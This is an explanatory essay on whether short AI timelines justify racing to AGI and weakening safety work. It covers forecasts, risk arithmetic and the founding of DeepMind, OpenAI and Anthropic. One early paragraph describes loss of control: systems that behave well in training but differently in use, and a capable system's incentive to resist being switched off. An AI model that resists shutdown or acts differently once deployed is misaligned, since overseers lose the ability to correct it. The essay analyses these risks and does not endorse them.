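# Short AI timelines as a reason to race and to cut safety corners

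## What is the argument for racing, and what does it assume?

Some AI developers and government officials argue that a responsible company, or a democratic state, must build the most powerful AI before anyone else does. They add that such AI is only a few years away, so building it first may justify shortening tests, weakening safety commitments or bypassing procedures. A race here means a competition in which each party expects a large reward for finishing first and speeds up because of its rivals. Critics reply that acting on this argument creates the dangers its supporters cite.

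People on both sides use a few terms loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A timeline is a forecast of when one of these will arrive, and someone with short timelines expects AGI or transformative AI within a few years.

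The central danger in the debate is loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Developers train AI largely by rewarding the behaviour they want. Rendall and colleagues explain that many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently in use. A very capable system would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since that would prevent it from reaching almost any goal. Haste matters because it leaves less time for alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

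### The five premises

In full, the argument for racing needs five premises. The "speaker" is the company or state that makes it.

1. AGI is near.
2. Someone will build it whether or not the speaker abstains.
3. Whoever builds it first gains lasting influence over what happens next.
4. The speaker would build it more safely, or use it better, than the rival who would otherwise come first.
5. The speed gained is worth the safety work lost.

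Companies and governments fill in these premises differently, and a third version, the appeal to emergency, can attach to either.

| Premise | Company version | National version | Emergency version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near | A few model generations away | Within the planning horizon of today's governments | Sooner than normal procedures can finish |
| 2. Inevitable | Rival laboratories have the same methods and money | China will build it if the United States does not | Rivals will not wait for permits and reviews |
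| 3. First-mover influence | Revenue, a voice in regulation, power to set industry norms | Military and economic dominance | Time lost now is lost for good |
| 4. Better hands | This company takes safety more seriously | A democracy would use the power better than an autocracy | Those who receive the exemption will not abuse it |
| 5. Worth the cost | Shorter tests, looser commitments | Lighter regulation, less cooperation with the rival | Suspended rules |

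Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a "race to the top" theory that a successful, careful company pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices. A company may be able to do this from near the front, without winning outright. But a state that wants a decisive advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all its rivals, needs a real lead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, added a fifth premise to the national version in June 2024. He argued that racing can improve safety, because a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China will not attack before the United States wins the race, and will afterwards either give in to intimidation or be defeated with acceptable losses.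 The plan also assumes that Washington will want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the current Trump administration.

The emergency version of the argument depends most on when AGI will arrive. A two-year review is a serious obstacle if AGI is eighteen months away but a minor one if it is fifteen years away. The Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is an example of this version.

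### Why a near date is not enough

The first premise, that timelines are short, gets most of the attention, and it does not support racing on its own. If AGI is three years away, a rival's head start is hard to make up, but there are also only three years to learn how to control AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. They add that a race would shorten the time for alignment research and draw people and money away from it.

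Some simple arithmetic separates the two effects. Let *w* be the chance that the speaker arrives first, *s* the chance of catastrophe if the speaker does, and *r* the chance of catastrophe if a rival does. The total risk is *ws* + (1 − *w*)*r*. Suppose that racing raises the speaker's chance of winning by Δ*w*, to *w′*, and that the resulting haste adds Δ*s* to the danger of the speaker's system and Δ*r* to the danger of the rival's. Then racing lowers the total risk only if

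Δ*w*(*r* − *s*) > *w′*Δ*s* + (1 − *w′*)Δ*r*.

The left side is the benefit of having the more careful party win more often, and the right side is the added risk from everyone hurrying. Suppose the speaker's system would carry a 10% risk and the rival's 20%, and racing raises the speaker's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. Before counting the effect of haste, racing lowers the overall risk by two percentage points. If haste adds three points of risk to both systems, the race makes the world less safe, even though the speaker is twice as careful. If haste adds only one point, racing is the right choice.

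That inequality doesn't include a date, so a short timeline matters only if it changes the size of the terms. It tends to increase both sides, because a month of lead and a month of lost testing are each a larger share of the time left.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as catastrophe. Someone who regards a rival's victory as a disaster in itself, however well the rival's AI behaves, will set *r* very high. If *r* is 80%, the benefit in the example rises from two points to fourteen, and almost any amount of haste looks worthwhile. This view of a rival's victory is most of what makes the national version of the argument persuasive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this reasoning to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than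 fall behind, and that several powers doing so at once would amount to global Russian roulette.

### Same date, different dangers

People who agree that AGI is a few years away still disagree sharply about how dangerous that is. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra attributes most of this disagreement to takeoff speed, roughly the time between AGI and superintelligence. Both terms are vague, so Cotra proposes a more tangible measure. If, in 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make each calendar year?

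On the fast view of takeoff, AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, then takes weeks or days to develop technologies that humans would have needed centuries to reach. On the view that specialists call "slow", self-improvement also depends on factories and chip plants, so the same transformation takes a few years. Many people who worry little about catastrophe expect no takeoff at all. They think automated science will make research modestly faster, or merely keep it from stagnating.

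The third premise depends on this choice. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country can probably impose its will on everyone else. If automated research merely keeps economic growth at 2% a year, being first in AI is worth about as much as being first in any other industry. Other factors could also make being first less valuable. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead quickly.

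However, the fast takeoff that would make a short lead decisive would also leave the winner only months to notice and correct a misaligned system. If takeoff is slow or doesn't happen, there is more time for correction, but also less reason to think that coming second would be fatal. Supporters of racing sometimes assume a fast takeoff in the third premise and a manageable one in the fifth, and they need to explain how both can be true.

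Cotra warns that the people who expect AGI soonest, within a year or two, are disproportionately likely to be using a weaker definition of it. They should therefore expect a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The most widely cited measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. This measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended.

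That figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace held, models would manage tasks that take a full working month by about August 2027 and a working year by about autumn 2028. Many short timelines are based on extrapolations like this.

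The trend in METR's time horizons has held up better under scrutiny than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

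A bigger doubt is that the tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR itself cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Models did noticeably worse on the tasks in its November update that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful, and models fell short of humans at grading philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times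 longer than Google's.

For the racing argument, however, it may be enough that AI speeds up AI research, even if it cannot do every job. METR examined this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusions that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.) Outsiders cannot check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations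 were unsure how to interpret it.

Forecasts of AGI itself vary with the definition as much as with the forecaster. Two co-founders of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind illustrate this:

- Shane Legg, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. Legg uses the term for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks one would expect of an ordinary person.
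- Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, so in roughly 2028 or 2029, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The proposed test is severe: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

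Forecasters outside the laboratories give much later dates, but for a much broader milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answers, assuming this happens this century, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events. These dates are compatible with Legg's, because an AI might match an ordinary person at most mental tasks long before it outperformed 90th-percentile lawyers, therapists and diplomats at everything they do.

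### How earlier forecasts fared

The panel's late dates carry less weight because such panels have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

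Some of the misses were very large. In 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

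This is partly a self-assessment, since Todd had argued publicly for short timelines, but most of these numbers are easy to check. A bigger limitation is that the underestimates mainly concern benchmarks and, to a lesser extent, AI companies' revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. So the record gives good reason to shorten estimates of when AI will be able to do something, but much less reason to shorten estimates of when the world will change as a result. The third premise depends on when the world will change.

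Corrections to forecasts can also overshoot. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this much too conservative because a new model had reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although the two are not strictly comparable because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

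### The price of a wrong date

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, considers what a country loses if it races towards a date that turns out to be wrong. The article, a reply to Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027, appeared on the national-security site Lawfare. Kannegieter argues that leaders who believe an existential contest will be over in a few years can rationalise almost anything. Kannegieter's precedents are the red scares, which ruined lives and livelihoods, and the domino theory, which helped to draw the United States into Vietnam and into support for coups in Latin America.

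Racing would also harm research, though less obviously. A state that thinks it has three years to go might see a need to nationalise laboratories, shut out foreign scientists or ban certain large models. If it actually has thirteen, those measures would stifle the innovation and collaboration that alignment depends on. The state would also lose much of the technical progress and trust between governments that the extra decade could have allowed.

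Kannegieter's reasons for doubting the 2027 date look weaker now. Kannegieter states that language models cannot reason, citing GPT-4's failures at five-digit arithmetic and a best score of 43% on a set of abstract puzzles. AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Kannegieter also remarks that most tasks lack the clear win-or-lose signal that let AI master Go. This point holds up better, and is close to the weakness METR found in November 2026. The forecast is not yet settled. Legg's estimate, which uses a modest definition of AGI, would make it more likely right than wrong, while Hassabis's would make it a year or two early.

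None of this affects the argument about the harm racing would do if the date is wrong. Supporters of racing can reply that waiting is the worse mistake, because a country that rushed needlessly can readmit foreign scientists and restore its rules, but a country that waited while a rival built superintelligence may never get another chance. That is persuasive for losses that can be reversed, but less so for a war, a dangerous system already in use, or a rival that began racing only because it was provoked. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing to superintelligence, but think it may start if it comes to believe that the United States is.

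Better security at the laboratories and more alignment research are useful whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2045. But skipping a safety test or seizing a company makes sense only if AGI comes early, so anyone who proposes either needs much stronger evidence for an early date than a trend line on software tasks.

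## What part did expected AGI play in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took AGI seriously when most of their field did not, and they worried about what it might do. But at first, hardly any of them claimed it was only a few years away. From OpenAI's founding onwards, they relied mainly on two other premises of the argument for racing: that someone would build AGI whether they did or not, and that they would handle it better than whoever was leading. Short timelines became important a little later, when the founders needed very large sums of money.

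### DeepMind: a long plan and a single team

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Legg had already published a forecast for human-level AI. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), a blog post from the previous December, gives it as 2025 to 2028, with a 90% confidence interval from 2018 to 2036. Legg started from the prediction that machines capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second would be commonplace by 2020.

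At the end of 2011 Legg kept his forecast but stated it more exactly, as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. The mean is later than the mode, or most likely year, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple problems it had not seen before.

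These timelines were long. If the two tails of the 2009 interval were equal, Legg gave human-level AI about a 5% chance of arriving before 2018. Legg's forecast has barely changed since. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg still put that chance at 50%, with full AGI three to six years later. Legg raised the 2028 figure to 65% in November 2026. The timeline is now short mainly because sixteen years have passed since DeepMind began.

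Hassabis's route to AGI was longer still. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine profile based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, that Hassabis had decided by the age of 20 what had to be in place before he started on AI. He ran a video-game studio, closed it, and took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain forms concepts. At a futurist conference in August 2010, he presented his plan to copy the broad methods by which the brain processes information. He thought earlier researchers had been mistaken in trying to write down all the rules of thought or to replicate the brain's physical networks. DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, including cancer and climate change.

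The scientific ambition came first, and nothing in that plan required beating a rival. Peter Thiel, who supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million, had a different reason for wanting AGI. He had told the same conference a year earlier that his main worry was AGI taking too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline.

DeepMind's founders were more afraid of AGI itself than of any competitor. Legg called AI the number one risk of the century in an early interview. According to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quoted in *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best researchers into one team. They would work in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project, and concentrate on making superintelligence safe. A single team would have nobody to race against, but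 everyone else would have to trust the team and its owner.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. According to one of Hodson's sources, the two companies had by then signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of any future AGI technology. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on that board. Google would therefore have owned DeepMind without being able to take control of its AGI on its own. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement, so this account of its terms relies on anonymous sources.

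Accounts differ on why Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google. Hodson writes that the company had plenty of cash and a plan to fund research by designing games, while the review of Mallaby's book describes growing money trouble and a dislike of fundraising. In both accounts, Google's resources were part of the appeal. Hassabis evidently cared more about having the means to reach AGI than about the price. He turned down a higher offer from Facebook after concluding that Mark Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

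The safeguard seems to have weakened. In 2021 The Verge reported that a separate board, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. It also reported that the original board's scope and membership had always been unclear.

### OpenAI: "someone other than Google"

Sam Altman made nearly all of the argument for racing in an email to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had concluded that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the people building it would receive start-up-style pay.

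The email says that AGI is inevitable and implies that Google would be the wrong owner, but it gives no date. Its logic would be the same whether AGI was five years away or thirty, as long as Google was ahead. A month later, Altman proposed that the mission be to "create the first general AI" and use it for individual empowerment, with safety as "a first-class requirement". That message appears in Tech Emails, an online archive of the exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit.

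Musk's hostility to Google was partly personal. He had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 but lost to Google. In 2026 he testified that OpenAI grew out of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to Musk, Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk then asked what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He also recalled that Google had all the money, computers and talent (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

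This was a litigant's memory of events from a decade earlier, but Musk's emails from the time express the same fear. In February 2016 Musk told OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, that DeepMind was causing "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

That phrase was a hostile description of what Hassabis considered the safe option, a single careful team that would avoid a race. OpenAI's founders thought that one team, however careful, would hold too much power, and that many people with similar AI systems could keep each other in check. Both arguments are about safety, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether a second laboratory helps. The choice between them depends on whether rushed development or concentrated power is the bigger danger, and knowing when AGI will arrive doesn't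 settle that.

Mallaby reports that Hassabis also took OpenAI's founding as a betrayal. Musk and Reid Hoffman, another OpenAI donor, had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board and then backed a competitor.

OpenAI's public launch announcement on December 11, 2015 was much gentler. It named no rival and said it was "hard to predict" when human-level AI might come within reach (OpenAI, 2015). When it did, the announcement said, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI would be a non-profit, encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. Its funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Musk had privately pressed for the $1 billion figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google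 and Facebook were spending.

Altman had also proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published.

OpenAI's commitment to openness had limits from the start. Three weeks after its launch, a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely agreed. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and AI can improve very suddenly, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AGI approached, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing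 was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

OpenAI did disclose part of this. On an early mission page, it said it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. It mentioned the value of openness for recruiting only in the emails.

### Short dates and the need for money

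Musk made the first short forecast in the founders' correspondence, as a reason to hire faster. In February 2016 he guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years, though it might not pass 50%. He added that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Sutskever replied that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas, and that talented people mattered more than large computing clusters.

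In a July 2017 email headed "The business of building AGI", Sutskever argued that the simplest old ideas about neural networks had been right and had only lacked hardware. He wrote that breakthroughs tended to come from experiments lasting seven to ten days, because researchers lose track of longer ones, so hardware speed determined what they could discover. He expected that speed to rise tenfold a year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he thought, overnight experiments might be large enough to produce AGI given the right algorithm, which would take another two to four years to find. That put AGI at 2023 to 2025 at the earliest.

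The same email included a request for eight times as many graphics processors as soon as possible, an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and spending that would grow exponentially each year. Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for AGI, and that the funding would give OpenAI a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI was created. The request for capital now rested on the near date and the first-mover premise as well as the two premises in Altman's original email.

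Sutskever's forecasts were too early. He expected AI to solve robotics, prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions by mid-2020, but it had done none of these by then. His underlying bet on hardware proved much more accurate than his dates. That bet also became part of OpenAI's plans. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI could persuade reputable people that AGI might happen within ten years, and that those people were far keener to invest than to donate.

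While negotiating a for-profit structure for OpenAI in September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions and had led them to neglect the question of who would control AGI. They now feared that Musk would. In their letter, which is included in Tech Emails, they agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" but objected that Musk's proposed terms would allow Musk to do the same. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly the main motivation, and how it connected to Altman's political goals. Musk ended the talks that day.

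So the distrust that had produced OpenAI reappeared inside it within two years. In an email of January 2018, Brockman still hoped to keep the "moral high ground". He wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, reversing the Cold War slogan "better dead than red", which critics now apply to the race with China. Three months later, OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI.

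Others doubted that OpenAI could compete. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned that publishing research without Google's resources might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. Musk left the board in February 2018. By December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without dramatic change at 0% and said it needed "billions per year immediately". In March 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with any excess going to the non-profit. In its draft announcement, OpenAI gave the growing cost of computing as the reason.

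### What the lawsuit settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable purpose of the non-profit, to which he had given $38 million. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

Musk's lawsuit made public much of the correspondence above, but it didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims.

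By the time of the trial, Musk was also running xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, which complicates the story that he was a safety campaigner deceived by colleagues. The judge called it ironic that Musk, despite the risks, was "creating a company in the exact space", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*. SecurityWeek reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified in the case, thought the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself threatening humanity.

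### Anthropic: building in order to influence

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Giving his side of the split years later, Amodei denied that the reason was OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, or commercialisation as such, and described a disagreement about how to develop AI and whom to trust to do it.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic predicted that AI would have a very large impact, possibly within the coming decade. It warned that nobody knew how to train powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that rapid progress might set off competitive races. Its main reason for building advanced models was that researchers need them to study some safety problems that don't appear in weaker ones. Unlike Altman's argument in 2015, this one would give a careful laboratory a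 reason to build powerful AI even if it had no hope of finishing first.

Anthropic's pitch to investors was closer to an argument for racing. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on fundraising documents in which Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This applied the first-mover premise to the next two or three years, though it concerned commercial leadership rather than the arrival of AGI. Although a company seeking billions of dollars has an obvious reason to tell investors that the opportunity is about to close, Anthropic's leaders were still willing to make the claim.

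In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes starting out as a biologist hoping to treat major diseases, then joining the AI field in 2014 after deciding that AI would eventually be the most effective way to do it. Amodei soon came to see serious risks too, and concluded that their size depended on the choices of the people building AI. This conclusion led to the "race to the top", in which a careful company spreads its practices by publishing its methods and by hiring people whom competitors also want. Amodei insists that the idea is not to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one.

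Amodei also acknowledges in the essay that a leading company has more influence over others but accelerates the whole field by being ahead. The 2023 pitch and the 2026 essay are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, since a company that wants to influence the leaders has a reason to stay among them. Neither document settles which motive came first. Anthropic wrote the pitch to raise money, while Amodei wrote the essay to argue for legislation and defend the company's record.

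The hope of curing diseases sooner may create the most pressure for speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can bring cures forward, each year of delay means more deaths, so even a developer with no competitors has a reason to hurry. Amodei nevertheless argues for slowing down, and calls building AI too fast "reckless".

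### Did each company answer an earlier one?

In a common account of this history, people founded each laboratory to counter the last one, and each then became another competitor. This account fits OpenAI well but fits DeepMind and Anthropic less well.

| Company | When its founders expected AGI | Whom they feared | What they would do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | About 2025 to 2028, on Legg's forecast | No particular rival | Gather the best researchers in one team; later, put AGI under an ethics board |
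| OpenAI (2015) | "Hard to predict" in public; from 2017, perhaps within a decade | Google, including DeepMind | Run a non-profit, publish research, spread the benefits |
| Anthropic (2021) | Very large impact possible within a decade, as stated in 2023 | Careless developers and, as stated in 2026, authoritarian states | Study safety on advanced models and set an example for the industry |

When DeepMind was founded, there was no AGI company of comparable importance for it to counter. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, but their published reasons concern how the whole industry behaves. Musk helped found OpenAI to counter Google and then started xAI to compete with OpenAI, which makes xAI a clearer second case than Anthropic of a company founded to counter another.

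As the second half of the account says, each newcomer became a competitor. OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for staff on the day it launched. That morning, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" for OpenAI's staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By 2023, after ChatGPT's popular success, Hassabis was telling Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Mallaby also writes that OpenAI had rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

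None of the newcomers replaced the company it distrusted. Google carried on and gained a well-funded competitor, although Altman had written in his email of someone other than Google arriving first, as though a new lab would take Google's place. A founder who expects to be more careful than the incumbent therefore has to consider both the chance of overtaking it and how it will react to being chased.

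The founders reply that the technology was coming anyway. Sutskever's account of progress partly supports this, because if AGI needed mainly old ideas and faster chips, no single laboratory could prevent it by abstaining. Google and Facebook were also already spending heavily on AI in 2015. Amodei now argues similarly that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Hassabis has reportedly reached a gloomier version of the same view. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, Hassabis thinks invention is succeeding but stewardship is failing, because competition with China makes it hard to slow down alone.

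The *Book review* questions whether a race was inevitable. It argues that Mallaby's evidence points to Musk and Altman starting one for reasons unrelated to China, and that nuclear non-proliferation treaties show that states more hostile than today's United States and China can still cooperate. But those treaties required governments that already feared the weapons, and few governments feared AGI in 2015. Musk testified that he met President Obama that year to warn about AI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

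Even if AGI was coming anyway, the founders had some influence over when it would arrive and how many companies would compete to build it. They also gave regulation little chance to work before starting their laboratories. In June 2015 Altman and Musk were planning a public letter on the constraints that AI would need. Altman suggested holding it back until their own laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed.

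## Is it safer if a careful developer builds it first?

A company that says "better us than them" is claiming that the outcome would be worse if it stayed out. To test that claim, we have to weigh the company's chance of overtaking its rival against the danger of making the rival hurry.

### A test for joining the race

Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a rival leads, and *c* the risk if the careful company leads. Let *s* be the chance that the company's entry makes it the leader, and *d* the risk that its entry adds by speeding everyone up. If the company stays out, the total risk is *r*. If it enters, the total is *sc* + (1 − *s*)*r* + *d*. Entry therefore makes the world safer only if

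*s*(*r* − *c*) > *d*.

This is the earlier inequality for racing, applied to a company that starts with no chance of leading, but *s* now means something different.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let *r* be 30%, *c* 20%, *s* 25% and *d* three percentage points. Entry gains a quarter of the ten-point difference, or 2.5 points, and costs three. The total risk rises from 30% to 30.5%, so the world is slightly worse off, even though the company would be a much safer leader than its rival. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

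| Change to the example | Gain (points) | Cost (points) | Total risk after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3 | 30.5% |
| *s* rises to 50% | 5 | 3 | 28% |
| *d* falls to 1 point | 2.5 | 1 | 28.5% |
| *c* falls to 10% | 5 | 3 | 28% |
| *c* rises to 25% | 1.25 | 3 | 31.75% |
| *c* rises to 28% | 0.5 | 3 | 32.5% |

With the original values of *r*, *c* and *d*, the company needs a better than 30% chance of leading. If *c* is 28%, entry can't help, because even a company that was certain to lead would gain only two points. Competition may push *c* up towards *r*, as the careful company drops precautions to keep pace.

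The company also can't choose these numbers separately. Suppose cutting tests raises its chance of leading from 25% to 50% but also raises *c* to 26%. The gain is then two points, less than it was before the company cut the tests.

The value of *r* depends on whom the company would displace. People who make this argument usually have the most reckless competitor in mind, but a newcomer might instead take the lead from another fairly careful developer. If that developer's risk were 22%, the gain would be half a percentage point.

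### What a careful company could do at the front

The strongest case for a careful developer to build large models begins with safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives examples of safety methods that work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written set of principles. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge the answer. Anthropic also expected that, if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

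That last point gives a careful company something useful to do even if alignment is impossible. In that case, Anthropic wrote, its role would be to show that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI. If alignment is hard but solvable, it would find safe training methods and spread them. If alignment is easy, what Anthropic does would matter much less.

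But a safety researcher may not have to work for a company that builds the models. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. If developers agree, outsiders could study the most capable models without adding another competitor. They would still need the developers' permission, and someone at each company would have to act on their findings.

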